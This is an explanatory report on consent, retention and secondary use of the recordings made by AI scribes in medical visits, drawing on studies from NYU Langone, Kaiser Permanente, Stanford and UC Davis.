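# Consent and Secondary Use When AI Systems Record Professional Conversations

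## How AI scribes record a conversation and where the recording goes

An AI scribe is software that records a professional conversation, transcribes it and drafts the written note for the professional. Hospitals and software companies also call it ambient documentation or ambient listening, because it runs in the background while people talk. Doctors are its best-documented users, but therapists, lawyers and office workers now use similar tools for sessions, client calls and meetings. The software vendor usually processes the audio on its own or rented servers. This raises the questions of whether the people in the room agreed to the recording and whether they agreed to what happened to it afterwards.

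Doctors like the tool because it saves them typing. They spend roughly 2.3 hours on paperwork for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer. Several trials have found that scribes reduce this burden.

US physicians have adopted AI scribes quickly. Doximity, an online physician network, surveyed its members in spring 2025 and found that 20% used voice-based documentation such as AI scribes. That rose to 29% in the survey round that ended in January 2026. Doximity's respondents are not a representative sample of the profession, but the American Medical Association's 2026 survey had a similar result, with 28% of physicians using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, according to Becker's *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*.

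*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) classed 1,744 (62.6%) of the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, as adopters of AI scribes in June 2025. The study counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter once the system had begun installing a scribe, so some of the 1,744 may have had few clinicians using one. Microsoft's DAX Copilot (now part of Dragon Copilot), Abridge and ThinkAndor made up more than 80% of the installations.

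British figures are less certain. In August 2025, 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners who answered the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* were using a scribe. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) reported that 40% of 598 respondents were current users. Growth probably explains some of the gap, and differences in who chose to answer may explain some of it too.

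### One visit, step by step

A doctor who uses an AI scribe will probably ask the patient's permission before recording, although in most US states the law requires only one participant to agree, so the doctor's own consent is enough. The software does not ask the patient. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* tells nurses that they must get the patient's consent themselves before they turn the tool on.

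The clinician then starts the recording, often on a phone. According to UC Davis Health's *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* page for patients, clinicians using Abridge start, pause and stop the recording, and can pause it for anything the patient would rather leave out. If a nurse forgets to stop Microsoft's nursing tool, it keeps recording for up to 120 minutes. To leave a visitor's voice out of the documentation, the nurse has to pause it manually. The tool can also record without Wi-Fi and upload once the connection returns, so until then the only copy is on the device.

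Next, the audio goes to the vendor's servers. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* describes this process for one product, Noteless. A microphone records both voices, and the recording is uploaded to the cloud when the consultation ends. A speech-to-text model adapted to medical vocabulary transcribes it, and large language models guided by prompts and extra rules condense the transcript into a draft note. From the upload onwards, the vendor or its hosting provider has a copy of the conversation, and soon the transcript and draft note as well.

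In the United States, a contract called a business associate agreement normally governs what the vendor may do with this data. It binds the vendor to the rules of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, when the vendor handles patient information for a health care provider. Paul Lukac, chief AI officer at UCLA Health, warned in the Oman Observer article that if a doctor picks a scribe without such a contract, the vendor's own terms of service govern the recording.

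A usable transcript has to show who said what, and the software sometimes gets this wrong. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* points out that if the software attributes a sentence to the wrong speaker, a clinician's question can become a fact reported by the patient, or a relative's illness can become the patient's own. The drafting stage then selects and rearranges what was said. Penn Medicine's *Ambient documentation (AI scribe) frequently asked questions (FAQs)* tells patients, "Small talk is filtered out," but it is filtered out of the note after the microphone has already picked it up.

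People at the vendor may also see the material. Early versions of these tools typically sent the recording, transcript and note to a third-party company for human review before the doctor saw them, according to Gerke and Simon's *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* (2025). Newer versions skip that step. Microsoft still lets selected employees open recordings or transcripts in limited circumstances, to resolve a support ticket or to check clinical accuracy while improving its models.

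Finally, the clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Only the signed note enters the medical record, where the patient can read it. Far fewer hospital staff can see the transcript than the note. In Microsoft's nursing product, for example, only the nurse who made the recording can open the transcript, and only during the current shift. Patients typically cannot get the audio or the transcript.

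One appointment leaves several records. In *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026), the law firm Foley & Lardner lists audio, transcripts, summaries, draft notes and system logs. It advises hospital lawyers that each carries its own access, retention and disclosure risks.

### How long the copies last

Retention periods range from the time it takes to complete the note to several years. The vendor EverHealth deletes the audio as soon as the clinician finalises the note. Under Commure's *data retention policy*, the company keeps everything for six years. Even scribes that the user has deleted from their account stay in encrypted storage for legal and audit purposes. Some vendors let the clinic decide, and Jane's *AI Scribe* guide describes settings that range from immediate deletion to indefinite storage. The table adds the periods for two health care providers that use Abridge, UC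 Davis Health and the medical group CPCMG, and the separate limit for dictation in Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*.

| Source of the period | What it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|
| EverHealth | Audio | Until the clinician finalises the note |
| UCLA Health, in the Oman Observer | Audio and transcript | 14 days |
| UC Davis Health (Abridge) | Recordings | 30 days |
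| CPCMG (Abridge) | Audio and transcripts | 30 days |
| Microsoft (Dragon Copilot) | Audio and transcripts of visits | Up to 90 days |
| Microsoft (Dragon Copilot) | Voice dictation and its text | 180 days |
| Commure | Patient details, audio, transcripts and notes | 6 years |
| Jane | Recordings | The clinic decides |

Commure says it keeps audio for six years because of data retention regulations. Other vendors working under HIPAA delete it within days or weeks, so they evidently interpret their obligations differently.

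A patient would have trouble finding these retention periods. Abridge's public privacy policy (2025) excludes patient recordings, leaving their handling to the company's contracts with hospitals, and refers patients to their own provider's privacy notice. Microsoft's FAQ for nurses gives two answers that seem to conflict. The answer about playback states that "Audio files aren't retained after processing", but a few lines later the page gives a retention period of 90 days for audio, transcripts and drafts. This probably means that the nurse loses access to the audio while Microsoft keeps it. A nurse who read only the first answer could in good faith misinform a patient. The part of the page written for patients gives no retention period.

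Deletion dates also cover less data than they appear to. Microsoft anonymises data within 90 days and trains its models only on the anonymised version, but its FAQs give no deletion date for that version. Its other FAQ describes data for model improvement as "deidentified or pseudonymized". Pseudonymised data usually has names replaced with codes, which someone holding the key can reverse.

Official guidance tends to favor keeping recordings for a short time. *Regulating the drafting fiction* reports that NHS Scotland wants session data "automatically deleted" unless there is a legal or operational need to keep it. But keeping recordings longer also has benefits. Gerke and Simon note that once the recording is gone, a doctor who suspects an error in the transcript has only memory to check it against. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* adds that a verbatim record preserves the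 patient's account in the patient's own words, which a clinician's summary may play down. The same article acknowledges that a stored recording is exposed to hackers and that a transcript that differs from the signed note can surface in litigation. Neither a short retention period nor a long one is plainly in every patient's interest, so a patient could reasonably want to know the period before agreeing to be recorded.

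### What a recording keeps that a note leaves out

Older ways of producing doctors' notes all discard most of the conversation. A doctor writing by hand puts down what seems important. A doctor who dictates usually does it alone after the patient has left, so the audio contains only what the doctor chose to say. A human scribe intrudes on the visit by sitting in the room and hearing everything, but types the note as the visit goes along and keeps no other record. In each case, someone chooses what to record, and the rest is not kept. With an AI scribe, the doctor still decides what goes into the note, but the system has already made a fuller record of the conversation.

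*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that physicians used to keep asides and off-the-record remarks out of the permanent record, but the audio and transcript now contain them even if the physician cuts them from the note. As long as those files exist, a party to a complaint, malpractice case or other legal inquiry could ask for them. Whether the files count as part of the official health record is an open question.

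Recordings can also include information about people other than the doctor and patient. If a husband comes to the appointment, his voice is on the recording. A patient explaining her insomnia may mention her brother's drinking or a friend's divorce. A doctor taking notes by hand would probably write "family stress", but the transcript keeps the details about the brother, who was not in the room and was never asked for consent. The same study recommends that developers deal with such incidental references in the transcript as well as in the note.

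### What a patient is agreeing to

The standard account of informed consent in medical ethics has four elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorisation. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) list them in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, a study at the New York hospital system NYU Langone. Disclosure means that the clinician tells the patient what will happen and what the risks are, and comprehension means that the patient understands this. The choice is voluntary if the patient can refuse without pressure or penalty. Authorisation means that the patient gives permission rather than merely failing to object.

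Consent to an AI scribe can fall short on disclosure, comprehension or authorisation. Disclosure is incomplete when a doctor pressed for time asks only whether the patient minds a tool that helps with notes, without mentioning an audio recording. Michael Turken, a physician at the University of California San Francisco, said in the Oman Observer article that this may happen. Patients may also not understand the technology well. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) surveyed 55 patients in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic, and six reported understanding it very well, though the sample is small and nobody had yet explained the tool to them. Nor do clinicians always seek authorisation. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 63% of the scribe users routinely asked for consent.

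Voluntariness is the hardest element of consent to observe from outside. Gerke and Simon discuss a hypothetical patient, XY, who wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms and has declined the scribe on the consent form for that reason. The medical assistant remarks that most patients consent. The doctor explains that the notes now depend on the tool and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in, and raises no questions when the doctor later invites them. The record would show that XY agreed, but XY did so under pressure, and the doctor lost information that the visit was partly for.

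American informed consent law may not require any of this. It typically covers treatments and procedures, and Gerke and Simon argue that a tool that only transcribes is unlikely to count as either. They think the ethical duty to disclose is probably broader than the legal one. Privacy and wiretapping laws cover some of what informed consent law leaves out.

The four elements describe how a person agrees, but not what the person is agreeing to. With an AI scribe, that could be at least three things: the recording itself, the vendor's processing of it, and any later use beyond the note, such as training AI models, research or sale. HIPAA permits some of that later use without asking the patient, once someone has removed identifying details to a legal standard.

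Patients seem to distinguish between accepting an AI scribe and sharing their data with its vendor. In Lawrence and colleagues' survey of 103 NYU Langone patients, 77 were comfortable with their physician using the tool, and 61 did not want their data shared with the vendor. At least 35 patients, about a third of the sample, were therefore in both groups, even though a cloud-based scribe cannot work without sending data to the vendor. Some of them may have taken "shared" to mean keeping or selling the data, in which case they were distinguishing processing from reuse.

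Courts can also distinguish consent to one use of a recording from consent to another. In *US v Hollern*, which Gerke and Simon cite, a chiropractor's patients had signed forms authorising recordings for medical purposes. The chiropractor used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment. The patients' consent did not cover that use, and the chiropractor was convicted under the Federal Wiretap Act.

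Later uses of the recordings vary considerably. *Beyond human ears* warns that people who describe a health problem to get help with it may not expect a company to train its algorithms on the conversation or build products from it. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* proposes reusing the transcripts for clinical audit and patient safety. A patient could welcome the audit but object to the product development, and a single consent at the start of the visit does not let them agree to one and refuse the other.

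## The New York study: consent falls when patients are told more

In a study by Lawrence and colleagues, fewer patients agreed to an AI scribe when they were told more about it. The researchers presented two sample descriptions of the tool to 103 NYU Langone patients. After the brief description, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to its use, compared with 57 (55.3%) after a longer one with details about the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement.

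The difference is 27 people, or about a third of those who had agreed at first. This is a net figure, so if any of the 19 patients who declined after the brief description agreed after the longer one, more than 27 went from yes to no. Those who changed their minds were apparently willing to have software write the doctor's notes, but not on the terms that came with it. A doctor who gave only the brief description would have recorded all of them as consenting.

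### How the researchers ran the study

The study had two separate groups of participants. For the first, the researchers emailed 34 clinicians who had taken part in an early pilot of AI scribes at NYU Langone, and 18 agreed to let them visit between March and December 2024. Most worked in internal medicine or primary care and had been in practice for more than ten years. The researchers watched the clinicians introduce the tool to patients and ask for verbal consent, then interviewed the clinicians straight afterwards.

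To protect patients' privacy, the researchers recruited through Dscout, a commercial research app, instead of surveying the patients in those rooms. They looked for NYU Langone patients who said they had already had a visit with an AI scribe. Each received $30 for a 60-minute survey about their own visits and a set of hypothetical ones. The two descriptions were in the hypothetical part, so the answers did not affect whether any visit was recorded. Many of these patients had presumably agreed to a scribe at a real visit, which makes it more notable that 46 of them did not agree after reading the longer description.

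### What patients would hold back

Patients' comfort depended on the topic. At a routine physical, 65 of the 103 said the scribe would not change how they behaved. But 36 (35.0%) said they would be more likely to censor themselves when talking about mental health, 42 (40.8%) about sexual health and 53 (51.5%) about illicit activity. At least 34 of those 53 must have accepted the scribe when given the brief description, so a patient can agree to the scribe and still not talk freely in front of it.

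Fear of legal trouble seems to explain part of the drop in consent. Eighty patients (77.7%) wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. One patient wrote of being "terrified" that, in the current political climate, someone could use women's health information against them.

These are predictions about behavior, but doctors in Toronto reported similar behavior in their clinics. Seven of the 17 family doctors interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* thought the scribe affected what some patients would disclose. One patient agreed to it at first and later asked the doctor to turn it off. Another did not want a sensitive matter recorded even though the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient did not want anyone or anything else forming an opinion of him, a concern that a short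 retention period would not have addressed.

Patients' comfort in the New York survey also depended on what the software would do. Sixty-five were comfortable with it writing routine notes, 44 with it supporting treatment plans, and 31 with it supporting diagnosis. A hospital that later added diagnostic suggestions to its scribe could not assume that patients who had agreed to the note-taking would accept them.

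### What patients wanted to know, and whom they would blame

When deciding whether to consent, 99 of the 103 patients cared about how the audio would be used, 99 about where it would go, and 101 about who could access it. Many also wanted a clear way to opt out, and some asked whether they could withdraw their consent later.

The researchers asked whom patients would hold responsible if something went wrong. The answers depended heavily on the type of failure.

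| Held responsible | For medical errors linked to the scribe | For data security breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 66 (64.1%) | 6 (5.8%) |
| Vendors | 25 (24.3%) | 79 (76.7%) |
| Hospitals | 11 (10.7%) | 17 (16.5%) |

The clinicians agreed that they had the final say on the note and that vendors were primarily responsible for data security. They were more inclined than patients to see responsibility as shared, and they pointed out that the hospital's legal and IT teams have to vet these products.

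Several patients said they agreed to be recorded because they trusted their doctor, although most patients thought that keeping the recording secure was the vendor's job. One assumed that a hospital of that standing would have had its lawyers and HIPAA specialists approve the tool. A doctor may be a good judge of whether the note is accurate, but often has little basis to vouch for what the vendor does with the audio.

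### What the doctors said

Many of the 18 clinicians did not know how the vendor stored or secured the data, and wanted to find out before using the tool with patients. One doctor had asked the product team, who replied that the data would be stored for up to a year and that they would study the transcripts to improve the technology. This made the doctor uncomfortable. A patient who had agreed to the tool only for note-taking would not have known about that secondary use.

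Doctors elsewhere have similar gaps in their knowledge. One of the Toronto doctors, at a rural walk-in clinic, did not feel able to fully answer patients' questions about storage and access. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026), a review of research on AI scribes, cites a New Zealand survey in which 66% of general practitioners had read the terms and conditions and 59% routinely sought consent.

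Even a well-informed doctor would struggle to find time to explain the scribe. The doctor at the walk-in clinic estimated that explaining it to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute visit, or up to half the appointment. A New York physician who was counting every second of a visit called consent plus an explanation "a waste of time", and another did not want to be involved in consent at all. Asking can also make some patients suspicious, because they wonder why the doctor needs to ask.

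Some clinicians dealt with this by choosing for the patient. In New York, a few relied on a "gut feeling" about who would dislike the scribe, and some of the Toronto doctors did not introduce it in visits they expected to be stressful. This is considerate and probably spares some patients an awkward conversation, but it replaces the patient's decision with the doctor's guess. A doctor who wrongly guesses that a patient won't mind the scribe will ask someone who finds it hard to refuse.

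"Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one of the New York physicians asked. Gerke and Simon suggest that a patient may fear the doctor will label them difficult or take their concerns less seriously, and may agree simply to avoid making a bad impression before treatment begins.

Some patients face more pressure to agree than others. Patients with low health literacy, or from cultures that prize deference to authority, may be more hesitant to question a physician. Others have no practical way to change doctors, because their insurance covers few or they lack transport to reach another one, so they may have little real freedom to refuse.

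### Testing the result

The longer description, under which consent dropped from 81.6% to 55.3%, contained more facts than the brief one. O'Kane and colleagues read the drop as evidence that consent is sensitive to framing, and Lawrence and colleagues use the same word. "Framing" is not quite right, because it usually means presenting the same facts in a different light, as when a surgeon quotes a survival rate instead of a death rate. If patients changed their answers because of the additional facts, the brief description had failed to disclose something that mattered to their decision.

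It is hard to tell which facts mattered, though, because patients learned about the AI features, the storage and the companies together. They also answered the same question twice, and some may have taken the extra detail as a hint that they should worry.

An experiment on a different device separates some of these effects. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients 16 pairs of labels for a hypothetical AI smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Patients picked the device they would be more likely to use. The labels varied eight features separately, so the researchers could estimate how each affected the choice. Making data sharing opt-in rather than opt-out raised the probability that patients would accept a device by about 11 percentage points. Telling them that a health care provider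 checked the results raised it by about 18 points, and information about the device's added value over usual care by about 16.

Data terms therefore affect patients' choices even when everything else about a device stays the same. But the experiment suggests that telling patients more need not reduce consent. Some information reassures them, and consent in New York might have fallen less if the longer description had emphasized the doctor's review of each note. The comparison is limited because a heart-monitoring watch does not record a private conversation, and because patients in the experiment were choosing between two devices, whereas a patient in a clinic can refuse the scribe altogether.

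The New York sample is another weakness. The patients' mean age was 37, about four in five had a college degree or postgraduate education, and nearly half reported household incomes of at least $100,000. All spoke English. One doctor in the study had a practice where 75% of patients spoke Spanish, which the product did not support.

Older and less educated patients might answer differently, but the evidence does not show in which direction. In the English fracture clinic that Kathiramalai and colleagues surveyed, more than a third of the patients were 60 or over, and fewer had been to university than in the New York study. Of the 54 who answered the questions about scribes, 26 (48.1%) said they were likely to opt in, not far from the New York figure after full disclosure. Sixteen (29.6%) said they would be less open with the doctor. Thirty-six wanted to give consent either every time the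 tool was used or at every visit. Eight of the 21 patients aged 60 or over preferred that the clinic not use the tool at all, compared with none of the 15 aged 45 to 59, although these groups are too small to support firm conclusions. But in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, most respondents were 70 or older, and most found the scribe acceptable after experiencing it.

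The most serious doubt is whether people would do in a clinic what they said they would do in an app, where refusing a paragraph of sample text has no consequences. Real refusals are much rarer, and Lawrence and colleagues themselves cite a rate below 0.5% at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California. Patients elsewhere have agreed in similar proportions to a form that disclosed a good deal about the data, which suggests that Kaiser's patients didn't agree simply because they had heard little about it.

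That form comes from the Mayo Clinic's hospital in Jacksonville, Florida. *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital* (Godsey, Galloway and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 9,522 patients whom staff had asked to accept cameras and sensors in their rooms, including audio and video monitoring. The form stated that the hospital or external partners could use the data to develop technology, and that patients could decline without affecting their care. Of these patients, 9,125 (95.8%) consented and 184 (1.9%) refused or later revoked their consent. For the rest, consent was missing or could not be obtained.

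The hospital's consent figures may not mean that the New York survey greatly exaggerates how many patients would object. The hospital's system differs from a scribe because its stated purposes include patient safety, and a sick patient may welcome being watched. It was also easy to agree without much thought, since patients typically received the form with other paperwork during hospital or emergency department registration. Godsey and colleagues warn that a documented yes does not prove that the patient understood the form or chose freely. They suggest that some patients may have treated the form as routine, paid little attention because they were acutely ill, or worried that refusing would affect their care despite the written assurance.

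The two kinds of evidence probably err in opposite directions, because refusing is too easy in a survey and too hard at a registration desk or in a consulting room. The share of patients who would refuse a scribe if they understood the terms and felt no pressure is probably somewhere in between, but neither study shows where. A hospital could get a better estimate by randomly assigning real patients to a brief or a full explanation before their visits, with someone other than the doctor taking their answers. Until then, the 55.3% figure is a weak forecast of what patients would do, but it is better evidence that many people who accept a brief description have objections they were given no reason to raise.

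### The two-step proposal

Lawrence and colleagues reviewed public documents from health care organisations and found that clinicians most commonly asked for verbal approval at the visit. Written forms were the second most common method. In their materials, vendors largely left consent to the hospitals.

The researchers propose asking twice instead. The hospital would tell patients about the scribe before the visit, for example through the online patient portal or at the front desk, giving them time to read about it and ask questions. The clinician would raise it again immediately before the appointment, when patients could confirm or change their decision. Patients in the survey had asked for an easy way to opt out. The researchers go further by recommending opt-in, which keeps the scribe off until the patient agrees.

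The researchers also say patients should be told what the tool can and cannot do, how the hospital and vendor protect the data, and how the tool might affect medical decisions. Patients should also learn what the vendor's role is, how its responsibilities differ from those of the clinician and the hospital, and whether there are limits on withdrawing consent later. The researchers want this consent kept separate from the general form that patients sign to accept treatment.

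Both steps address concerns raised in the interviews. Early notice saves time in the appointment and lets patients think it over without the doctor watching, and one patient suggested the front desk for that reason. The second step addresses one doctor's feeling that it would be "sneaky" not to ask when pressing record. But the clinicians also saw problems with asking early. People agree to forms without reading them, as one physician noted, or miss them and lose the benefits of the tool. Gerke and Simon suggest a short video on the benefits and privacy risks, with staff available for questions afterwards, which might reach some patients who would skip a form. The New York researchers did not test their proposal, so it is unknown how many patients would read the first notice or feel freer to refuse at the second step.

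The proposal also allows partial consent by type of visit. A patient could accept the scribe for routine visits and decline it for mental health assessments, which would help the many patients who expected to censor themselves on particular subjects. The proposal does not offer a separate choice about what happens to the data, even though 61 of the 103 patients (59.2%) did not want theirs shared with the vendor.

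## Refusal counts and patient surveys at Kaiser Permanente, Stanford and UC Davis

Kaiser Permanente's refusal rate of under 0.5% comes from far more visits than any other evidence that patients accept AI scribes. About one patient in five opposed the scribe in each of the surveys at Stanford and UC Davis. These figures measure different things, and none shows whether patients would accept secondary use of the recording.

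### Kaiser Permanente's refusal rate

According to Kaiser Permanente, 7,260 of its Northern California physicians used a scribe in 2,576,627 patient encounters between October 2023 and December 2024. Aaron Tierney and colleagues reported on this first year in *NEJM Catalyst* in 2025. Their report is the source of the refusal rate that Lawrence and colleagues cite for patients who learned of the scribe from signs or a spoken explanation.

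If that rate held across the whole rollout, there were at most about 13,000 refusals against more than 2.5 million recorded visits. These numbers are large enough that chance is not a concern. It is less clear how many of these patients had to give an answer. Kaiser's summary of the rollout says patients "are informed that the AI scribe is in use". *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, an American Medical Association article on the 2023 pilot, describes handouts and posters but adds that doctors obtained consent before recording. Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* also says clinicians seek the patient's approval.

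A patient whose doctor asks permission has to say yes or no, but a patient who walks past a poster has to raise the subject in order to refuse. In its analysis of official guidance, *Regulating the drafting fiction* similarly distinguishes notice, which informs patients that AI is present, from consent, which asks them to decide. If some Kaiser patients received only notice, part of the low refusal rate comes from people who were never asked.

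The count probably also overrepresents willing patients and keen doctors. It covers visits rather than people, so someone who accepts the scribe at six appointments appears six times, while a doctor may not ask again after one refusal. The top third of users accounted for 89% of all activations, according to Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction*. Kaiser's experience therefore comes largely from a minority of doctors who liked the tool and had plenty of practice introducing it.

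Kaiser's patients may also have had less to object to than patients elsewhere. Kaiser does not keep the audio, and Kristine Lee, one of the physicians who led the project, said that for the pilot they wanted a product that did not need their patients' data for training. But Kaiser changed vendors before the 2024 rollout, and the second product's terms may have been different. Patients may refuse more often at a hospital whose vendor keeps recordings for years or trains models on them.

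Kaiser also surveyed patients after visits with a scribe and received 118 responses. Two-thirds were comfortable with the technology, 26% were neutral and 8%, or about nine people, had some discomfort. That 8% is at least 16 times the refusal rate. Feldheim (2025) reports in *AI scribes save 15,000 hours* that none of the patients, including those who were uncomfortable, said the scribe had made the visit worse.

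### Stanford: a survey after the visit

Between May and July 2025, Stanford Health Care added questions about the scribe to the survey it routinely emails to patients after a visit. The questions went to English-speaking adults whose clinician had used the scribe. Clinicians had to tell everyone in the room about the recording before starting it, and patients could decline.

Of the 2,202 patients who completed the survey, 1,620 (73.6%) would like the same provider to use the scribe again, 416 (18.9%) would not, and 166 (7.5%) left the question blank. All 416 had just had a visit recorded so, assuming their clinicians followed the rule, they would all have counted as accepting in a tally of refusals.

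Stanford's survey may have drawn more favorable answers by calling the scribe "the secure recording AI tool". *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* acknowledges that the survey did not ask about privacy, trust or accuracy, or why some patients did not want the scribe again. Those patients were more likely than the others to have found it unhelpful, and less likely to be interested in new technology. Some of them may have had no objection to the recording but seen no benefit in the scribe.

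Among those who answered, 84.0% of men and 76.1% of women wanted the scribe again. One possible reason for the gap is that some women shared the New York patient's fear that someone could use women's health information against them, but the Stanford data don't test this.

Stanford could not calculate a response rate, so the 2,202 respondents might be most of the patients who received the survey or a small fraction of them. The researchers suspect that people who like technology were more likely to reply. People with a complaint may also have been eager to reply, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. The survey went only to patients whose visits had been recorded, so it left out anyone who had refused the scribe.

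### UC Davis: a survey before the launch

*Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025) reports what patients at UC Davis Health in Sacramento thought of AI scribes before their doctors had them. In early 2024 the hospital emailed a survey to 9,171 people who had seen a primary care doctor there within the past year. About a fifth (1,893) completed it, and another 549 started but did not finish. Of those who finished, 904 (48%) expected the scribe to have a positive effect on the visit, 630 (33%) were neutral and 359 (19%) expected a negative effect.

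These answers are predictions about the visit and do not show how many patients would consent. A patient might expect the scribe to make the conversation worse but agree to it as a favour to the doctor, or be neutral about the conversation but refuse over concerns about the data.

The patients also had little information about the tool. They read a description of a tool resembling a cell phone that listens to the conversation and creates notes, which the physician then reviews. The description did not mention a vendor or where the audio would go, and patients were asked to focus on the note-taking. Concerns about accuracy made up 39% of the comments on possible drawbacks (515 of 1,330), concerns about privacy and security 15% (203), and concerns about being recorded at all 13% (177). Accuracy might have led by less if patients had read as much about the data as about the notes.

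Leiserowitz and colleagues write that the New York study supports their finding that most patients would accept a scribe. They cite the 81.6% who agreed after a brief description but omit that agreement fell to 55.3% after a fuller one. Their own description was also brief, so the comparison is fair, but it cannot show how UC Davis patients would react to a fuller description.

Younger patients were more sceptical, which surprised the researchers. Among those aged 18 to 30, 20 of 64 (31%) expected a negative effect, compared with 300 of 1,649 (18%) among those over 50. Leiserowitz and colleagues suggest that younger people worry more about privacy and about losing control of data that goes into a generative AI program. But the younger group was small, and in the English fracture clinic that Kathiramalai and colleagues surveyed, the oldest patients were the most opposed. Age therefore does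 not seem to reliably predict who will object.

About 87% of the UC Davis respondents were over 50, compared with 44.5% of the clinic population. Reweighting the answers to match the clinic's age mix would raise the unfavourable share only from 19% to about 22%, so the four in five who did not complete the survey are a bigger source of uncertainty.

Patients most often wanted to hear about the scribe when making the appointment (809, or 43%), while 602 (32%) preferred to learn of it on reaching the exam room. A participant in the focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* likewise wanted to "know about it, think about it, review it" before deciding. Both findings support the early notice that Lawrence and colleagues propose.

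UC Davis used the survey to prepare its physicians for questions about security and data retention. Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, interviewed 25 UC Davis physicians after the launch. Users had to watch an 11-minute training video that covered the rules, but some could not recall its contents. One knew that physicians must ask permission and document it, but could think of no other policy. Another believed that psychiatric matters should not be recorded but did not always pause the recording for them. Patients of these doctors would probably be asked for consent, but might not get a good answer if they asked where the audio went.

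### Why so few patients refuse in the room

The share of patients against the scribe rises from under 0.5% to nearly a quarter depending on when and how somebody asks.

| Place | Who answered | What the figure measures | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Patients given notice or an explanation | Refused the scribe | Under 0.5% |
| Kaiser Permanente | 118 patients after a visit with a scribe | Felt some discomfort with it | 8% |
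| Stanford | 2,202 patients after a visit with a scribe | Would not like it used again | 18.9% |
| UC Davis | 1,893 patients before the launch | Expected a negative effect on the visit | 19% |
| English fracture clinic (Kathiramalai and colleagues) | 54 patients in the waiting room | Unlikely to opt in | 24.1% |

Some of this gap is unsurprising, because a patient who ticks "would not like" may have only a mild preference and be willing to tolerate the scribe if the doctor finds it useful. Refusing a doctor in person is also harder than ticking a box. In the fracture clinic, 19 of 54 patients said they would be more likely to consent if their clinician recommended the scribe, and six said less likely. The 19 may trust their clinician's judgment or find it hard to go against, and their answers do not show which.

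Kaiser's own patients reported discomfort far more often than they refused, so differences between hospitals cannot explain all of the gap between Kaiser's refusals and Stanford's survey. The gap within Kaiser is narrower, perhaps because of the product, the explanation patients received or the wording of the question.

Alternatively, patients may have agreed willingly and then been disappointed. Stanford did not ask the same patients for their views before the visit, so its data cannot distinguish disappointment from earlier reluctance. In the UC Davis survey, about 19% of patients had a negative view of the scribe before they could have been disappointed by it. This hints at earlier reluctance, although they were answering a different question from Stanford's patients.

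Doctors also influence the count by choosing whom to ask, as some of the Toronto family doctors did. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* draws on interviews with the doctors in late 2024, after researchers had shadowed five of them in clinic and the other twelve had demonstrated how they used their scribes. "I usually just don't bring it up," one said of very sensitive appointments where the scribe would be new. Patients who never hear about the scribe cannot refuse it, so these visits add no refusals to the count.

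When doctors choose which patients to ask, refusals look rarer than they would if doctors asked everyone. But this selection cannot explain why objections were so much more common in Stanford's survey than refusals were in Kaiser's count. Stanford surveyed only patients whose visits had been recorded, so its survey also left out the patients doctors had chosen not to ask, and selection would make both figures too favourable to the scribe.

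Nobody knows how common the practice is. The Toronto researchers did not count how often it happened, and they left the room whenever a doctor decided not to use the scribe. Fourteen of the 17 doctors were satisfied with their product, so the study also provides little evidence about doctors who had given up on scribes. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians used a scribe in 18.2% of 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department, where use was entirely up to them. Patients in the visits with a scribe were somewhat younger and less seriously ill than the rest, but the records do not show which patients the physicians had asked.

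Some patients whom doctors choose not to record would have agreed to it. A clinician interviewed for *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* was at first selective about asking patients with eating disorders, expecting them to be less open, but later concluded that the scribe was not a barrier. Another preferred not to use it with patients who had delusions about devices listening to them, which seems a sound clinical reason rather than a way to avoid a refusal.

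Hospitals do not always record why a visit went ahead without the scribe, though doing so could resolve some of this uncertainty. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a 2025 pilot in which clinicians used a scribe in 5,403 of 8,100 visits. Neither the institution nor the vendor recorded why the other 2,697 went without one. Some patients may have refused or never been asked, and some clinicians may have preferred to type.

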